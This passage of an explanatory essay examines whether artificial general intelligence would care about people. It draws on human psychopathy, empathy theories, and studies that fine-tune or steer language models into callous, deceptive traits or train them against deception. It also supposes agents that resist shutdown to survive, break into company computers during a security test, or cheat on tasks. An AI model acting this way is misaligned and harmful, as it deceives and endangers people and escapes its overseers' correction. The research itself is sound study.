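The two drives would also have to be in proportion. Byrnes expects that an AGI with very strong sympathy would force bliss on people, and that very weak sympathy would have no effect. He infers that some range in between must have a useful effect without overriding the AGI's other motives, but nobody knows where that range is.

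### A gain of 10 and a loss of 30

A simple calculation shows why the strength of concern matters. Suppose an AGI can do something that gains it 10 and costs another person 30, and nobody will ever find out. Deterrence is then irrelevant, and the act is worth:

value = gain to the agent − (weight × loss to the other person)

The weight is how much the agent minds another's loss compared with an equal loss of its own. An agent with a weight of 0.2 goes ahead, because 10 − 6 = 4. An agent with a weight of 0.5 refrains, because 10 − 15 = −5. The dividing line is 10 ÷ 30, so the agent refrains only if it counts the other person's loss at more than a third of its own. The required weight rises in proportion to the gain:

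| Gain to the agent | Loss to the other person | Weight needed to refrain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | More than 0.03 |
| 10 | 30 | More than 0.33 |
| 20 | 30 | More than 0.67 |
| 30 | 30 | More than 1 |
| 90 | 30 | More than 3 |

Once the gain exceeds 30, even an agent that valued the other person as much as itself would go ahead. This can be reasonable, as when a town demolishes one house to build a hospital. But the gain in the table can be anything the agent wants. A person's second million is usually worth less to him than the first, so his temptations tend to level off. An AGI that wanted as much as possible of something would not have this limit, so a degree of concern that keeps a person honest might not be enough to keep the AGI honest.

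In an example from Byrnes that belongs near the top of the table, Alice, an elderly retired hospice nurse, is snowed in with her dying daughter, Beth. Nobody will ever know what Alice does. She could torture Beth out of curiosity, go and wash the dishes, or comfort her. Byrnes predicts that more than 90% of people in Alice's position would comfort her, and he is surely right. However, Alice has almost nothing to gain by doing anything else, so the example shows that her concern is above zero but not that it is above a third. The critic Byrnes was answering agreed that such concern exists but thought it weak compared with other incentives, and pointed out that many adult children do not look after their parents.

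Concern for strangers is presumably weaker still. Matthew Barnett, who debated the subject with Byrnes in the comments on *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), observed that people sincerely oppose genocide in faraway countries but few will pay much to prevent it. Most people are stricter about doing harm than about refusing to help. Still, an AGI with a perfect copy of human concern might give most of humanity a weight well below a third.

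Even a small weight on other people's losses would prevent a lot of casual harm when the AGI has a harmless alternative. If it could gain 9 without hurting anyone, it would take the harmful 10 only if it valued the other person's loss at less than one thirtieth of its own. But a small weight would not stop it from taking a large advantage that it could get only by hurting someone.

### Whether empathy comes free

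Byrnes assumes that programmers have to write concern for others into the reward function. Beren Millidge argued in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) that some of this concern may appear without anybody writing it in.

Millidge argues that a learning agent cannot experience everything, so it learns a reward model, which predicts how good or bad a new situation would be from similar ones in its past. The agent also needs concepts for understanding the world, and it would be wasteful to have separate concepts of a burnt hand for itself and for everyone else. Millidge estimates that complete separation would take at least twice the memory and twice the experience. The agent therefore uses much the same concept for both. When it sees somebody else burn a hand, the reward model, which learned from the agent's own burns, predicts something unpleasant. This prediction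 is, strictly speaking, a mistake, but it gives a purely selfish learner a reason to dislike another's pain.

The theory explains why people empathise more with those who resemble them. It also fits the finding that rats will refuse to pull a lever that feeds them if it also shocks another rat. An AGI that learned mostly from human writing might represent human experiences in much the same way as its own, and so come to care about them. Millidge acknowledges that this would be less likely because the AGI would have no body and would run in a data centre.

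Byrnes replied in *Against empathy-by-default* that an agent that winces at another's burn soon learns that no pain follows. He compared it to a child who loves tofu and may look forward to feta the first time he sees it, because they look alike, but who has a separate opinion of each after one bite. Suppose the agent predicts −5 for somebody else's burn, gets 0, and corrects half of the error each time. After five burns, the prediction has shrunk to about −0.16. Most adults still care about others' pain after seeing far more than five people get hurt, so something must protect their concern from this correction. Byrnes thinks it is an evolved mechanism that engineers would have to copy.

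In the comments on his essay, Millidge agreed that strong optimisation would probably erase the effect, and said he was not offering it as a full solution. He thinks it might give engineers a "hook", some naturally arising concern that they could strengthen through training before it faded.

Recent experiments suggest that learned concern for others may fade more slowly than a learned taste for a food such as feta. *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior* reports four online experiments with 1,500 American adults, which tested whether people can learn to value another person's happiness because it predicts money for themselves. Participants did come to care more about that person. USC Dornsife, the college where the researchers work, describes the effect as subtle but says it lasted after the rewards stopped. This gives Millidge some support, but the participants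 already had social instincts, which may have sustained the new concern. A better test would use artificial agents with no social drives and see whether any concern for others survived long training.

Millidge's explanation of psychopathy is less convincing. He thinks psychopaths have a generally poor reward model, which causes recklessness and trouble learning from punishment as well as weak empathy. That would fit Peter, the car thief, but not Daniel, the swindler, who plans carefully and knows exactly what he wants.

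### The only general intelligence anyone has met

Another reader objected that Byrnes treats the ruthless agent as normal and human kindness as the oddity that needs explaining, even though humans are the only general intelligence anyone has observed and most of them are thoroughly social. The reader added that the skills that make an AGI frightening, such as deceiving people, negotiating and predicting what they will do, are social skills, which in humans are closely linked to perspective-taking and moral awareness. Perhaps somebody could build an agent with these skills but without moral concern, but the reader thought Byrnes had to show this rather than assume it.

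Human psychopathy is evidence that understanding people is at least partly separable from caring about them. The callous boys whom Jones and colleagues tested had no trouble understanding false beliefs, but they cared less than other boys about a victim's feelings. However, all of them had grown up with at least some social instincts. A child learns to read people over years of wanting their company, and nobody knows how well an agent would learn this if it wanted only information from people.

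The objection is weaker as a claim about what is normal. The world's eight billion people inherited their social instincts from the same ancestors, so for this purpose they are closer to a single case than to a large sample. They show that intelligence and kindness can go together, but not how often the two would go together in minds with a different history.

### An alien or a damaged human

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thinks that comparisons with humans mislead people in a more basic way. In *Sympathetic Minds* (2009), he distinguishes empathy, predicting another mind by putting oneself in its place, from sympathy, feeling what one believes the other feels. He regards both as peculiarities of the human brain, which uses itself as a model of other people because they are too complicated to understand from scratch. Once the brain did this, he argues, only a small evolutionary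 change was needed to make a relative's pain hurt, which led people to help their families and allies.

A computer can instead run a separate model of a person, with different algorithms if those work better, and keep the results apart from its own goals. Yudkowsky's standard example is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. It would see people roughly as a person sees a machine with levers, where one lever produces coins and another fires a bullet. It might smile at people if smiling helped, or keep a treaty for fear of reprisals, but it would never be anybody's friend and would not feel that it was missing anything.

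If this is right, the word "psychopath" makes such an AI sound too human. Daniel lacks concern for others, but he gets bored, enjoys luxury and likes to win, so other people can guess what he wants and sometimes bargain with him. An AI with no human instincts might want something nobody had thought of, and studying callous people would teach us little about how it would behave.

Yudkowsky's argument applies most clearly to an AI whose designers never set out to copy the brain. The AGI in Byrnes's scheme would have some human drives and lack others, so it would be neither an alien nor a psychopath. Yudkowsky and Millidge also disagree about whether a mind would use the same concepts for itself and for others, which researchers could investigate. Millidge thinks this is efficient, so an AI may develop a little sympathy without being designed to, while Yudkowsky expects no sympathy because he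 thinks the concepts are easy to keep separate.

### Whether part of the copy would be enough

The most hopeful reply to Byrnes is his own suggestion that two or three of the innate reactions behind human social life might account for nearly everything that matters. The hundreds of others might be subtle details, such as how a stranger's smell affects a person's mood. An AGI that lacked those details could be socially awkward but still kind. People's social instincts also vary a good deal, yet most people don't become dangerous, and S.M. stayed friendly after losing her amygdala.

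The difficulty is that an agent that searches for plans will tend to find the gaps in its own concern. Suppose an AGI cares about people's losses as much as its own, and its copied instincts recognise harm correctly in 99% of harmful plans. It has a harmless plan worth 9. It also considers some plans that would gain it 10 and cost people 30. Whenever it recognises the harm, such a plan is worth −20 and it picks the harmless one. But if it overlooks the harm in even one of them, that plan looks like a clear 10, and it picks that one instead. If its mistakes are independent, the chance of this is:

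| Harmful plans it considers | Chance that it picks one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% |

A person with the same instincts might be fairly safe, because people seldom consider a thousand ways of doing anything. The AGI would be dangerous even though it was not callous, and its makers might find nothing wrong when they tested its reactions one at a time.

One of Byrnes's commenters pointed out that planners face this problem with all their knowledge, not just ethics. An agent that always trusted its most optimistic prediction would build bridges that fell down. Any AGI that works in the real world must therefore have learned to distrust plans that look too good, and the same habit might protect people. It would help less with people than with bridges, because the agent finds out it was wrong when a bridge falls, but may not learn from its own experience that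 it has failed to recognise somebody's suffering. It would then go on making the mistake until a person who could see the harm was able to correct it.

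## Psychopathic traits induced in language models

Developers train language models to predict human writing and then adjust how they answer, so most of the models' decency comes from imitation rather than from a copy of the human social instincts. People have also written a great deal about swindlers like Daniel, and a model that can imitate a kind nurse can imitate them too. Experiments on language models can therefore show whether an artificial system can act like somebody who understands people without caring about them. These experiments are only partial evidence about the kind of AGI Byrnes fears, which would search for ways to reach a goal instead of imitating anybody.

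### Thirty-six statements

In *“Dark Triad” Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) first studied 318 human volunteers. The volunteers filled in questionnaires about empathy and the Dark Triad traits (psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism), judged moral dilemmas, gambled, and played a game in which they could lie for money. The best predictors of their psychopathy scores were two measures of emotional empathy, one of which covers enjoyment of other people's suffering. Adding how often they lied or how well they said they understood emotions did not improve the prediction.

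The researchers then tried to produce the same traits in seven older language models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. They fine-tuned the models, which means they trained the finished models a little more on a small set of examples. Each example paired a statement from a personality questionnaire with the darkest possible answer. For instance, the model was trained to "strongly disagree" that it usually feels guilty when it hurts others. There were 36 statements for Machiavellianism, 40 for narcissism and 64 for psychopathy. For OpenAI's models, the researchers left out 20 psychopathy statements that broke the company's rules.

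Afterwards the models answered a different questionnaire, which shared no items with the training, and took some of the volunteers' other tests:

| Average result | Before training | Trained on psychopathy | Trained on Machiavellianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy (1 to 5) | 2.16 | 3.58 | 3.86 |
| Machiavellianism (1 to 5) | 2.73 | 3.96 | 4.22 |
| Cognitive empathy (1 to 5) | 3.62 | 3.84 | 3.63 |
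| Accepts harm that does too little good | 22% | 50% | 54% |
| Lies told, out of 3 | 1.03 | 1.53 | 1.43 |

The training contained no moral dilemmas or lying games, so the models had not simply memorised the answers. Lulla and colleagues point out that it also contained no instructions to deceive people or reject empathy. But teaching a model to deny feeling guilty already gives it a fairly clear description of the character it should play.

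They also argue that the models reproduced the patterns found in people with each trait. The evidence for this is weaker. Training on Machiavellianism raised psychopathy scores more than training on psychopathy did, though the missing statements may partly explain this. Models trained on psychopathy lied more, but lying did not help predict psychopathy in the volunteers. The training seems to have produced general villainy more than psychopathy in particular.

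Even so, it took very little training to induce these traits. Lulla told Crable that training a model on a few wrong answers to trivia questions can be enough. After researchers taught one model that Paris is the capital of Germany, it made racist remarks and talked about killing humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Lulla also found that prompts encouraging kindness had less effect than prompts encouraging the dark traits, possibly because the models already described themselves as kind. Before any training, the models in the 2026 study averaged more than 4.5 out of 5 on both measures of emotional empathy, so they had little room to score higher.

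### Turning up three features

Cameron Berg, who compared AI with psychopathy in 2022, later ran a more direct experiment with Lulla. In *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026), they changed the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B, one of the models from the earlier study, without retraining it.

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, which are hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second program that breaks these lists into "features", each of which tends to be active for a particular kind of text. Berg and Lulla had the model respond to 140 questionnaire items twice, once as a ruthless manipulator and once as a kind person, and looked for the features whose activity differed most. They chose three, labelled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences", and amplified them while the model answered new questions.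 For comparison, they also told the model to be deeply Machiavellian without amplifying any features.

| Average score (1 to 5) | Unchanged model | Three features amplified | Told to be Machiavellian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callousness | 1.77 | 3.73 | 5.00 |
| Pleasure in others' suffering | 1.25 | 2.33 | 4.42 |
| Wish to help | 5.00 | 4.00 | 1.83 |
| Cognitive empathy | 3.92 | 3.50 | 4.27 |

Amplifying the features roughly doubled callousness but reduced cognitive empathy only a little. This resembles the human pattern in which someone can understand others without being concerned for them, and is what somebody worried about a psychopath-like AGI might expect.

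Berg and Lulla report that the model did not become more deceptive, and suggest that its safety training may have protected honesty better than kindness. One of their two tests of deception was a game in which the model could mislead another player about money. Its answers did not change even when they told the model to be Machiavellian, so the game was probably too insensitive to detect a change.

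The other test was a pair of questions from a set of twelve about everyday situations, such as whether to hide a defect in a car from a buyer. These two questions were more sensitive, since the Machiavellian model averaged 4.83 on the whole set, which would be impossible if its answers to both had stayed at the minimum of 1. Amplifying the features changed neither answer. But two questions are a small sample, and the same features made the model more willing to take credit for a team's work and to let a useful misunderstanding continue, both of which many people would call deceptive.

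In Berg and Lulla's figures, the three features together raised the average on the twelve questions by 0.77, less than the 0.85 sum of their separate effects (0.19, 0.34 and 0.32). Berg and Lulla nevertheless say that the combined effect was larger than the sum.

### Five runs of one model

Berg and Lulla report some enormous effects. Psychologists usually call Cohen's *d* of 0.8 large, and amplifying the features had an effect of 10.62 on the twelve everyday questions. The formula is:

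*d* = difference between the averages ÷ typical spread of the scores

The average rose from 1.38 to 2.15. This increase of 0.77 is roughly 11 times the typical spread of about 0.07.

The spread here came from asking the same model the same questions five times, with a little randomness in how it chose its words, whereas in a study of people it comes from differences between individuals. Suppose a man weighs himself five times, with readings that vary by 0.1 kilograms, then puts on a one-kilogram coat and weighs himself five more times. Dividing the coat's weight by the variation in his readings gives an effect of 10. If men's weights typically vary by 12 kilograms, dividing by that instead gives an effect of less than 0.1.

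Callousness still rose substantially, by nearly two points, or about half the length of the scale. The values of *d* are huge because the model answered consistently, so they cannot be compared with differences between human psychopaths and other people. Five runs of one model also do not show how another model would respond.

### A role or a motive

The models may have been playing a character without acquiring its traits, as an actor can play a murderer convincingly without wanting to kill anybody. Lulla and colleagues told the model during training that it was there "to simulate personality profiles for psychological study". Berg and Lulla found their features by comparing two characters they had told the model to play.

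The scores for cognitive empathy are especially easy to misread, because in both studies the models rated their own ability to understand emotions on a questionnaire. The Machiavellian instruction raised Llama's score from 3.92 to 4.27, but it is very unlikely to have made the model better at reading people. More likely, the score rose because a cunning manipulator would boast about that ability. To find out whether the altered models still understand emotions, researchers would have to give them problems with right answers, as psychologists did when they showed prisoners photographs of eyes.

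Some of the callousness may also reflect how the model describes itself rather than how it behaves. Berg and Lulla tried three other features, chosen only because their labels contained ideas like "narcissistic". Amplifying these raised callousness to 3.00 but did not worsen the model's choices in the everyday situations. Turning the original three features down did not make the model reliably kinder. Its callousness rose slightly, and it accepted harm that did too little good in 40% of dilemmas, up from 20%. If these features controlled how much the model cared about people, turning them down should have made it less callous and less willing to accept such harm.

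A model that is only playing a role can still hurt people, for example by stealing real money if it plays a swindler while controlling a bank account. But it may drop the role when the conversation changes, whereas an agent with a motive should pursue it in new situations, including ones that look nothing like a personality test. Neither study followed its models through a long task in which callousness would help them reach a goal and kindness would get in the way.

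### Giving an AI something to lose

Designers might try to add empathy to a system that can describe feelings without being moved by them. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues argue in *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023) that most work on artificial empathy makes the problem worse, because it teaches machines to recognise feelings and act sympathetically, which a psychopath can also do. They want AI systems to be vulnerable themselves, as a basis for empathy.

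Crable describes an earlier version of the idea by the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and his former student Kingson Man. In their version, a robot would treat certain internal variables as its "health" and try to keep them balanced. Harming someone would upset the balance, and doing good would restore it.

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain why a vulnerable agent would come to care about others. The agent it describes can be damaged and can die permanently. To survive long in an unpredictable world, the agent has to keep its options open, and other agents can help it do so by sharing food, information or work. It therefore has a reason to keep them alive and capable. As it comes to rely on them, it may begin to treat them as part of itself.

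The first half of this explanation gives the agent only a selfish reason to be kind, and that reason disappears when its partners stop being useful. The second half is more promising but more speculative. Vulnerability may help concern to develop, but it clearly isn't enough, because all human psychopaths are vulnerable and mortal. Daniel can go hungry, fall ill and die, and this has not made him care about the woman who lost her house.

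A simulation by Man and a colleague points the same way. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, created two agents that both needed food, only one of which could reach it. At each step this agent could eat or pass food to its partner. It learned from a reward for reducing its "drive", which in some versions included the partner's hunger:

drive = own hunger + 0.5 × partner's hunger

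The agent hardly ever shared when its drive included only its own hunger, even if it could see that its partner was starving. It learned to share when the drive included the partner's hunger. It then passed food mostly when the partner needed it if it could see the partner's state, and indiscriminately if it couldn't. The same general result held in two larger simulated worlds where agents could move.

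This result nearly demonstrates Byrnes's point that concern has to come from the reward function. It was also nearly guaranteed, since an agent that gets no reward for feeding its partner has no reason to do it. The simulation restarted for both agents if either went hungry for too long, but surviving longer earned the agent no extra reward. An agent that valued its own survival over many years might have learned to keep its partner alive, as Christov-Moore and Juliani's theory predicts.

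Making an AI vulnerable also creates a new danger, since an agent that wants to survive might resist being switched off or corrected. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge this but think a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be worse. They may be right, but an agent that fears death and cares little about people seems worse than either a caring agent or an indifferent one that doesn't mind being switched off.

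### Making "you" and "Bob" look alike

Another proposal, self-other overlap training, starts from the finding that altruistic kidney donors' brains respond to a stranger's pain much as they respond to the donors' own pain. The company AE Studio, where Berg worked, introduced the method in 2024. Its *Self-Other Overlap* describes the aim as making a model's internal representations similar when it reasons about itself and about others, without making it less capable.

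Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, tested the method on three language models. It works like this:

1. Give the model a sentence about itself, such as one in which it plans to steal something and must suggest a room to itself.
2. Give it the same sentence about a burglar called Bob.
3. Compare the numbers inside the model at one particular point, squaring each difference and taking the average.
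4. Adjust the model to make that average smaller, and repeat.

If two of the numbers were 2 and 5 for the first sentence and 4 and 5 for the second, the average squared difference would be (4 + 0) ÷ 2 = 2. Training would push this average towards zero.

In the test, the model and Bob both want to steal an expensive object, and Bob asks which room it is in. Pointing him to the wrong room counts as deception. The last two rows of the table cover different stories, which the researchers used to test how far the training carried over.

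| Deceptive answers, before and after | Mistral (7 billion parameters) | Gemma (27 billion) | CalmeRys (78 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob the burglar | 74% → 17% | 100% → 9% | 100% → 3% |
| Treasure hunt | 100% → 99.7% | 100% → 0% | 99.6% → 0% |
| Escape room | 99% → 59% | 99% → 7% | 100% → 0.5% |

Training reduced the models' deception, whereas asking them to be honest made almost no difference. The training worked better on the larger models, and the smallest still deceived people in the treasure hunt. A workshop version of the same paper put Mistral's deception at 95.2% before training and 15.9% after it, so the baseline is less stable than it appears in the table.

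The models may have learned only to name the room with the valuables, which is narrower than learning to be honest. A thief suggesting a room to himself would choose that one, so training the model to treat Bob's question like its own teaches it to give the same answer. That answer is also the honest one in all three stories. The stories don't test kindness either, since telling a burglar where to find the valuables is honest but doesn't help their owner.

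Critics raise the more basic objection that a helpful robot needs to know the difference between itself and others, and can use the same knowledge to deceive them. If somebody wants coffee, for example, the robot should bring that person a coffee, not get one for itself. Carauleanu and colleagues reply that they removed only some of the difference. At least 95% of the time, the trained models could still say where Bob would wrongly look for an object. This shows that the method did not destroy the distinction, but not that it removed the parts a model would need to lie skilfully.

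Later learning might also undo the overlap, for the same reason that Byrnes thinks untrained empathy would fade. In a second, somewhat reassuring experiment, an agent in a simple simulated world earned a reward for luring another into a trap. When the researchers added overlap training and left this reward in place, the agent began to behave much like one that had never had a reason to deceive. But the two kinds of training worked against each other throughout, so the experiment did not show what would happen if the overlap training stopped and the reward for deception continued.

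Overlap and vulnerability might work better together than apart. If an agent treats other people's losses like its own, it will protect those people only if it minds its own losses. An agent that minds only its own losses has no reason to protect anyone else.

### Cheating and recklessness

Questionnaires and stories about burglars are very different from the work AI agents do. How often agents cheat on ordinary tasks might be a better measure. For example, one agent could cheat on 1% of its tasks and another on 60%.

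The second agent is not necessarily more callous. A student who copies an essay may be devoted to his friends, and Daniel might never cheat at chess. An agent may cheat because its training rewarded finished work regardless of whether anyone got hurt, while another may play fair because its developers penalised cheating or because it detects that it is being tested.

Reckless behaviour is just as hard to interpret, even when it does real harm. For example, developers might tell an agent in a security test that everything around it is simulated, but a mistake in the setup has connected it to the internet. The agent might then ignore signs that its surroundings are real, break into a company's computers to finish its task, and make no attempt to hide what it did.

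This looks more like Newman's card players, who kept pursuing a reward after the odds had changed, than like a careful swindler. Still, the behaviour wouldn't show how much the agent cared about the people at the company. Someone who believes a building is a film set may set fire to it without wishing anyone harm, but someone who cared a good deal about possible occupants would check first. The lack of concealment is equally ambiguous, since an agent that thinks it is doing its job has no reason to hide its actions.

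A better test of concern would keep the task and the temptation the same and change only whether cheating hurts someone. Cheating would harm nobody in one version and cost a bystander money in the other, where the agent would have good evidence that the bystander was real. If the agent cheated equally often in both, the bystander's loss evidently had little effect on its decisions. If it cheated less in the second, researchers could raise the reward for cheating until the difference disappeared, which would give a rough idea of how much the loss mattered to the agent. They would still have to rule out that the agent was following a rule against hurting people, or suspected that somebody was watching.
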